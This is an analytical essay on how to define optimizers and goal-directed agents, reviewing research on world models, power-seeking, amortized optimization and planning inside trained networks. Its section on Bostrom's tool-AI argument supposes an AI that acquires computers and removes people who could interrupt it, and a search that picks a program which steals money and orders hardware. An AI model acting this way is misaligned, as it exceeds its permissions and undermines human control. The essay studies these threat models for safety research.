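The program that approaches the square root of 2 step by step has this property. If somebody changes x to 3 while it is running, the next steps bring x back towards 1.414. But changing x to −3 takes it out of the basin, and the program approaches −1.414 instead. Builders with a plan and materials are also an optimizing system, since they will replace a wall that somebody removes. A tree is one too, since it can grow a new trunk after being cut down, and so is even a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom.

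A satellite doesn't qualify, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either. If a water molecule gets out of the bottle, nothing brings it back, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

Flint applies the definition to whole systems and argues that we can't always identify a part that does the optimizing. He compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer in a person who earns money to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues see a gap in the definition because it doesn't determine which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

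The definition also excludes some ordinary mathematical optimization, such as a program that computes the cube root of b/4 from a formula. If somebody changes an intermediate result, no later step corrects the error, and the answer is wrong. A reviewer of Flint's essay argues that an agent must be able to learn, so that it can reach its goal in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, the reviewer says, the same concept covers advanced AI, the spread of bacteria and runaway global warming, although these dangers call for very different solutions.

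### Eight systems compared

In the table, a system steers its environment if it tends to bring about a particular kind of state and compensates for at least some disturbances.

| System | Does it receive an objective? | Does it search explicitly? | Does it steer its environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program solver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Disputed: it receives a set point | No | Yes |
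| Plant | No | No | Yes |
| Guided missile | Disputed: it receives a target | Usually not | Yes |
| Chess program | Partly: it receives a position, but its goal is fixed | Yes | Yes, within the game |
| Tabular reinforcement learner | Disputed: it receives rewards | Disputed | Yes, after learning |
| Natural selection | No | Disputed | Disputed |

The thermostat's set point is a single number, but it can determine an objective function. Suppose a room warms by one degree in the next ten minutes if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. With a current temperature T and a set point s, we can score the two options by how close they bring the room to s:

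f(on) = −|T + 1 − s|

f(off) = −|T − 1 − s|

At 18 degrees with a set point of 20, "on" scores −1 and "off" scores −3. "On" scores higher exactly when the temperature T is below the set point s, so a thermostat that follows the usual rule always returns the argmax. It is therefore an optimizer relative to a narrow class of objectives, in which only T and s vary. This class excludes the rewired heater discussed earlier, because the rewiring changes the scores but not the thermostat's inputs.

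Arguably, the thermostat receives only a number and we added the function, as with the program that receives b and returns the cube root of b/4. A supporter of the input definition should therefore accept both or neither. For Hubinger and colleagues, the set point doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an optimizer. As Demski notes, real thermostats represent their target temperature explicitly, but they compare it with a reading and don't compare options. He adds that in a more complex controller of this kind, there may be no single part that represents the target.

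A guided missile is a similar case. Its operator supplies a target, which the missile may track with a simple model. Demski believes missiles mostly calculate their course from explicit formulas, though he isn't certain. If so, a missile can represent a goal and calculate how to reach it, yet still fail the search criterion.

The tabular learner never receives its objective as a function. It gets one reward at a time for the actions it takes, which is a form of black-box access in which every query has real consequences. A common version looks up its estimates for all actions available in its current situation and takes the action with the highest estimate, just as the `argmax` loop would with a list of stored scores. Skalse's claim that the learner runs no optimization algorithm is reasonable only if this lookup is too trivial to count as a search.

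Natural selection tries out many organisms and keeps those that reproduce, so Demski classifies it as selection. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as optimizing inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes, but they call this an analogy that fails under close scrutiny. Nature doesn't store a fitness function and compare organisms against it, so natural selection isn't an optimizer under a strict reading of their definition. It is also unclear whether natural selection steers its environment, because the organisms it changes are part of the process.

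Of the eight systems, only the chess program clearly both searches and steers. An argument that uses "optimizer" for both properties may therefore apply to very few systems.

### Bostrom's argument about tool AI

Skalse finds this ambiguity in a passage about tool AI in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Tool AI is software that people would use to solve problems and that isn't supposed to act like an agent. Bostrom argues that if such software has a sufficiently sophisticated search method, it may plan how to search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. It may then find a plan that begins with obtaining more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it.

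Skalse objects that the argument doesn't explain how a powerful solver becomes a system that steers the world. A system can run an optimization algorithm without choosing its outputs for their effects on the environment. Even if the bakery's solver became a million times faster, it would still only return numbers of loaves and cakes.

The argument holds only if the software considers plans that include actions in the outside world as well as orders in which to check candidates, can predict how those actions would affect its chances of success, and can carry out the plan. The passage contains no argument for any of these conditions. It does include one relevant assumption, that the software may rate plans by the probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. That probability depends on what happens to the physical computer, whereas the bakery's profit formula depends only on the numbers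 of loaves and cakes.

Skalse's criticism is therefore justified if Bostrom's passage is meant to show that powerful problem-solving leads to goal pursuit in general. Levin's universal search is a counterexample, since it is a powerful solver but makes no predictions about the world. However, Bostrom words his argument as a possibility, and as a claim about what *might* happen in some designs, it is sound once the missing assumptions are added.

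One commenter describes such a design, a program that searches for the fastest way to answer a question by predicting how long each candidate program will take, then runs the best one. Suppose one candidate makes the computer's circuits emit radio signals, uses them to reach the internet through a nearby router, steals money and orders faster hardware. If it would still finish first, the search picks it. The commenter suggests rating candidates by a fixed formula for their running time instead of the actual time, so that extra hardware brings no advantage. The two designs may solve problems equally well, and the danger comes from what the objective measures.

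Other readers suggest different ways a solver could end up steering the world. Software that designs a cancer treatment is more useful if it considers side effects, costs and how people will react. A model detailed enough for this might include the software itself and the consequences of somebody switching it off. Skalse finds it plausible that a system which produces plans for acting in the world would behave like one that steers it, and considers this compatible with his distinction. Hubinger adds that a solver won't generally turn itself into a steering system, but a training process can change it from outside. Each argument adds a premise about the system's task, knowledge or training that Bostrom's passage leaves out.

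### Does every running solver steer its surroundings?

A more radical objection is that no system is only a solver. On this view, a running solver is always a physical computer whose states correspond to the steps of an abstract algorithm, and it produces its answer by rearranging matter. Every solver therefore optimizes its environment, even if only the part inside the computer's case. Confining its effects to the case is an engineering problem that engineers may fail to solve.

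Skalse anticipates this objection in his post and responds by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. The second computer isn't just a more powerful version of the first, and the first may even be better at solving linear programs.

Another commenter adds that changing the environment is not the same as optimizing it. For example, a solver might cause a power surge that blows a fuse whenever it starts. If the owner installs a stronger fuse, the solver doesn't cut the power some other way, so the blown fuse is a side effect.

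Flint's definition gives the objector some support. It counts a computer running gradient descent as an optimizing system, and its target set is the physical states in which the memory holds the right answer. On this view, Skalse's two computers have similar targets but differ in which disturbances they can overcome. Both may recover from a changed number in memory, but only the second resists someone trying to unplug it. The distinction becomes one of degree, though the difference is still large enough to matter. Skalse accepts that the distinction between solving and steering can break down, and says people should examine how far it does so in each case.

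The hardest case for the distinction is a solver that receives a description of the world. In a comment, a reader imagines encoding the world's dynamics as a logical formula and asking an extremely powerful SAT solver for actions that achieve some goal. The drinks machine from earlier allows a tiny version. Let L mean "the left button is pressed", with the right button pressed otherwise, and let T mean "tea comes out". With straight wiring, the formula is

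(L if and only if T) and T.

The only solution makes both statements true, so the solver returns "L is true". If nothing uses this answer, the solver hasn't steered anything, but if a motor presses the left button whenever L is true, tea comes out. The reader who proposed the case thought that a solver is only a solver if nobody carries out its plans, while one that acts in the world seems to be both a solver and an optimizer.

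The solver does the same calculation in both situations, so the classification depends on the connection between its answer and the button. Even with the motor, how well the system steers depends on how closely its formula matches the machine. If somebody secretly swaps the wires, it gets coffee, like the tea agent, unless a sensor detects the change and updates the formula. Demski similarly notes that a search inside a controller picks what is best according to a model, while we judge the controller by what happens in the world.

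### Structure or behaviour?

Hubinger identifies optimizers by their structure and Flint by their behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither approach can objectively establish whether a system pursues a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a behavioural measure that calls a decision goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it maximizes this function. A possible counterexample is a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering at random. This example is less damaging than it seems, because the measure is zero whenever a system can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may handle some of their cases.

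Specifying the mouse's goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and its route through the maze may be the same in all three cases. More experiments can distinguish some of these goals, but there is always a more detailed one to consider. A second mouse adds to the difficulty because each mouse's best decision depends on the other's. If the second mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

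Without further restrictions, a system's behaviour fits too many objectives. We can redescribe any choice rule as maximization, and Hubinger and colleagues note that this works even for a brick. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that we could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as having that goal. They conclude that any judgement about agency depends on a frame, meaning a choice of where the system ends, which variables matter, and what counts as a meaningful goal or adaptation.

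This dependence doesn't make every answer equally good. Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can still measure it once they choose one. Similarly, if we ask whether a thermostat responds when its user changes the set point from 20 to 22, the broken one does not, regardless of what we say about its goals.

Looking inside the system avoids some of these problems but creates others. Different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

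Rajcic and Søgaard support their scepticism with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly. However, these networks only sorted data points and didn't act to bring anything about. Their weights also completely determine how they sort, so if the tasks require different sorting, the weights must reflect that difference even though these classifiers failed to find it. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a goal can be difficult to read from a network's weights.

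No such experiment removes the limits of purely behavioural evidence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the door in mazes where all doors are red. It behaves the same in these mazes whether it has learned to look for doors or for red things. A maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door would show the difference, but only if somebody thinks of this test. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it effectively becomes the definition of agency, and mere imitation would qualify.

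Knowing a system's structure is therefore most useful for predicting what it will do in untested situations. For the tea agent's four wirings, structure makes no difference because a table gives the same choices as the `argmax` loop. With a fifth wiring, perhaps one where a button delivers both drinks, the table would have no entry, but the loop could still return an answer if the utility function covered the new outcome.

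Such predictions require a reliable link between internal search and coherent behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues assume this link but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behaviour. Filan still holds that agency is a fact about a system's mechanism, but he wrote in a later review of his post that he knew of no definition that would let people tell from the mechanism alone whether a controller is an optimizer.

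## What accepting goals as input reveals about a system

An experimenter can work out an agent's rule by watching its choices under all four wirings of the drinks machine. The opposite experiment keeps the wiring fixed and changes the goal. Suppose an agent familiar with the machine accepts either "get tea" or "get coffee" as its goal, and presses left for tea and right for coffee. Anyone who sees these two choices can infer that the wiring is straight without looking at the machine. Good performance on several goals therefore reveals something about the environment. It is less clear how much it reveals, and whether it also shows that the agent searches.

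### Recovering an environment from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this inference. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent always sees the current state. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities, which makes it a probabilistic version of the consequence map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

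The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action without randomizing. A simple goal is for a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

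To see how the method works, suppose the left button now gives tea with an unknown probability p and coffee otherwise. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- press left once, then get tea at most r times in ten more presses of the left button
- press right once, then get tea more than r times in ten presses of the left button

The drink from the first press doesn't count. That press only commits the agent to one alternative, and a good agent commits to the likelier one. If p = 0.3, the chances are:

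| r | At most r teas | More than r teas | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

As the experimenter raises r, an optimal agent switches from right to left at r = 3, which is the median number of teas in ten presses. This median is always within 1 of 10p, so p is between 0.2 and 0.4. With 1,000 presses instead of ten, the same method determines p to within 0.001.

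An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative, but only if its chance is at least 1 − δ times the other one. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ for any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each press adds two subgoals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, so the goal with ten presses has a depth of 21. For P = 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

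| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

The last column describes a poor agent, whose chance of success may be only a tenth of the best possible. If it maintains even this standard on very deep goals, its choices still determine the probabilities quite accurately, except for rare events. For P = 0.001, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about this transition.

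Real agents often do well on some goals and fail completely on others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

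Richens and colleagues conclude that building a general agent requires learning a world model. Their proof supports this if "learning a world model" means acquiring the information in one. They acknowledge that it does not show that the agent consults a model or plans with it. An enormous table with a good action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, and the experimenter could recover the probabilities from the table in the same way.

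The method can also recover a mistaken model. If somebody secretly swaps the wires, an agent that accepts both goals will press the wrong button each time, so it no longer meets the competence requirement. Richens and colleagues show that their proof still works if the agent is competent relative to its own model. The method then recovers that model, which here would be the old wiring. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the agent is competent in the actual environment or only relative to its own model.

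### One-step goals, random choices and hidden states

The method needs goals with more than one step. Suppose the goal is to get tea from the next press. The best choice is the left button if it gives tea with probability 0.3 and the right one with probability 0.2, and it is still the left button if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The choice shows which button is better, but the left button's probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal reveals no useful bound on any single transition probability. Two one-step goals were enough in the opening example only because we assumed that each button always delivers the same drink.

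*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, but requires δ to be below ½. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives has at least half the best possible chance of success, so with δ = ½ it could toss a coin every time and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also finds simpler goals for agents that do not randomize. For example, the experimenter can ask the agent to choose between getting tea on one press and getting coffee on each of three presses. With p = 0.3, the chances are 0.3 and 0.7³ = 0.343, so an optimal agent chooses the coffees. If it needs four coffees in a row, their chance drops to 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and it chooses the tea. These two choices imply

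(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³,

which places p between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs of tea and coffee, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the bound of Richens and colleagues. The goals also never need more than two alternatives, whereas "tea at most three times in ten presses" covers many different sequences of drinks.

The theorem extends to agents that cannot see the full state. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent may then achieve a goal without ever finding out, but it needs the real probabilities to choose the better alternative. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing those probabilities. The proof also sets no time limit, and the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

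An agent needs different knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue a new goal. Suppose a thermometer's reading and a room's temperature always rise and fall together. An agent can pursue any goal about them without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt when somebody warms the thermometer with a lighter. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work on changing environments and conclude that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. An agent can therefore accept many goals and still fail the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues use to define agents.

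### When most goals lead to the same kind of choice

A system that accepts many goals may behave similarly for most of them. Suppose an agent that maximizes utility chooses among four options, with a on one side and b, c and d on the other. We can assign the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the options in 24 ways. Each option is worth 3 in six of these, so the agent chooses the side with b, c and d in 18 of the 24.

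*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies this kind of count to choices that keep other outcomes within reach. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can walk into a ghost and die, or stay alive and later get a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have different utilities, staying alive is best in two thirds of the possible rankings. Turner and Tadepalli call choices that keep more outcomes available "power-seeking".

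Their general theorem replaces maximization with a condition on how choices change when options swap utilities. In the example with four options, swapping the utility of a with that of b, c or d turns any order in which the agent prefers a into three new orders in which it prefers the larger set. No two starting orders lead to the same new order, so the agent prefers the larger set in at least three times as many orders as it prefers a. In general, if n such swaps exist, the agent is at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one in at least n/(n + 1) of the orders.

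Because the proof depends only on these swaps, it also covers many agents that do not maximize utility. An agent that minimizes utility picks the option worth 0, which also belongs to the larger set in 18 of the 24 orders. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for satisficers, quantilizers and agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best. The argument extends to every rule that chooses among outcomes using only their expected utilities, provided the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one.

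Their technical sense of "retargetable" requires less than the ability to pursue a different goal when given one. A device that ignores the utilities and picks one of the four options at random meets the condition, because it chooses from the larger set with probability ¾ whatever order the utilities are in, although a device that always picks a does not. So a tendency to choose from the larger set is no evidence that a system uses its goal input.

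The result also depends on what the utilities describe. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, the player has five possible first actions. Suppose only climbing down a ladder leads to survival and the other four actions lead to death. If the utilities describe the actions themselves, most orders favour one of the four deadly actions. If they describe the final states of the game, most orders favour climbing down, since a surviving player can reach many more final states. Turner and Tadepalli consider the tendency over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

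The count gives equal weight to every rearrangement, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. People do not choose goals by shuffling utilities among outcomes, so a result that holds for three quarters of all orders need not hold for three quarters of the goals people actually set. If a designer wants option a and the system works as intended, it chooses a, however large the other set is.

Applying the theorem to trained systems requires further assumptions. The parameter is then usually the reward function used in training, so the training process is what can be retargeted, not the finished system. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewarding it for collecting objects cannot redirect it to the other rooms, and the theorem cannot be used to predict what it would tend to do there. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training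 methods to be more retargetable and to produce agents that seek power in the real world, but they call this speculation. They also note that training on a reward does not guarantee that the finished system pursues that reward in new situations.

### Learned answers without a search

A system that accepts many objectives may have learned their solutions instead of searching for them each time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods designed to do this for a family of objectives f(y; x), where y is the option and x specifies the objective. During training, a model learns to map x to a good y. Amos calls this amortized optimization because most of the computation needed to find good solutions happens during training and is shared across later answers.

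A quadratic objective gives a small example:

f(y; x) = −(y − x²)²

The best y is x². Suppose the model can represent only straight lines, and training minimizes its average squared error for x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result is a one-line program:

```python
def answer(x): return x - 1/6
```

For every x between 0 and 1, the answer scores at most 1/36, or about 0.028, below the maximum. The program is therefore an optimizer for this class of objectives if the tolerance in value is 0.03. It does not meet the explicit-search definition of Hubinger and colleagues, because it subtracts a constant from x and never compares options.

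For x = 3, the program returns about 2.83 instead of the best answer, 9, and scores 38 below the maximum. Poor results outside the training range can thus be a sign that a system has learned its answers, but a search with an inaccurate model of the world can fail there too. Good results outside the range don't prove that a system searches, since the formula x² is correct for every x.

Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never accesses the objective when it answers, and "semi-amortized" if it does. A semi-amortized version of the example could start from `x - 1/6` and then repeatedly move y uphill on f:

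```python
y = y + 0.25 * 2 * (x**2 - y)
```

The factor `2 * (x**2 - y)` is the slope of f at y, so each step halves the distance to the best answer. For x = 3, ten steps reduce it from 6.17 to 0.006. The learned starting point saves time, and the steps correct its errors.

In one of Amos's examples, a model that processes images solved 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Reinforcement learning can save computation in a similar way by training a policy that maps each situation directly to an action, instead of planning every action from scratch.

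*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts such learned mappings with direct optimization, in which a system chooses what to do by assessing the results of specific courses of action. Many systems combine the two. For example, a chess program may use a trained network to suggest promising moves and then search among them. A network's architecture alone doesn't show whether it optimizes directly, since a network that only passes information forward might still compare a few options while computing its output.

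The world-model theorem applies to both planners and fully amortized agents. If either is competent at deep goals, the transition probabilities can be recovered from its choices. To find out whether an agent searches, researchers therefore have to look inside it or test whether extra computing time improves its answers.

### Changing a target inside a maze network

Researchers have tested trained networks for two separate properties: a replaceable goal, and a process that plans or searches. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that track the position of the cheese. When they changed a single value in one of these channels partway through the network's calculation, the network often headed for the part of the maze that matched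 the edit and ignored the real cheese.

The researchers could not send the network to arbitrary places, and it did not always go to the edited position, just as it did not always go to real cheese. The experiment therefore shows that the network's target can be partly replaced, but not that the network searches, because it could use the cheese's position without comparing routes.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal. The network may still have been heading for cheese but with false information about where the cheese was, as if someone had lied to the tea agent about the wiring. An edit that made the network head for a different kind of object would be stronger evidence of a new goal.

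### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a version with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. "Model-free" means the training method gives the agent no separate model of the game to plan with.

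Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found an internal plan in such a network. The plan predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and also influences them. It becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to calculate before it makes a push it cannot undo. The paper shows that training rewards this behaviour.

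*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) continues this work on the same type of network. Researchers can extract the network's planned states and actions with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to its internal values. The network also solves 4.7% more levels if it gets extra time by receiving the first picture of a level ten times before it has to move.

These results are good evidence of planning, because a system that only looked up a finished answer would not benefit from extra time. They come closer to showing explicit search than the maze experiment does, but the network could also improve its plan step by step through repeated corrections, without scoring each alternative. The experiments do not show that the goal can be replaced. The positions of boxes and targets vary, but the task is always to put the boxes on the targets. Like the chess program with its built-in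 goal, the network handles new circumstances without accepting new goals.

### Goals and maps in a language model

A user can give a language model a goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model saw a text version of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes. The researchers used A* to determine which moves were on a shortest path.

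The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Every move was optimal in open grids of all sizes, but only 66.6% were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model can therefore take a new target position as input and move toward it, at least in this one task.

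The model's behaviour depended on more than the stated goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key was useless to an optimizer for the stated goal, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

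The researchers also trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values. These networks identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the model and its goal in roughly the right area, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids. The reconstructed map shows where things are but does not predict what each action will do, so it differs from the world model in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

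Such a map can help explain mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure may overstate the effect, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so a slightly misplaced goal can make a wrong move look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which they attribute partly to reducing a blurred map to single positions.

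Another set of small networks were used to predict the model's next ten moves. They predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model wrote out its reasoning and in 66.5% afterwards. Their best accuracy in predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3%, using values recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model therefore contains some information about future moves, but this information could come from either a learned mapping or a comparison of routes.

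To test whether the internal map affects behaviour, the researchers replaced internal values with values from a grid in which the model or its goal was in a different place. Replacing values in a single layer did not affect the model's choices, but replacing them in all layers at once did, though only at certain positions in the text. The study therefore shows that people can change the goal by changing the task's text, but it does not identify a component that stores the goal or one that searches for a path to it.
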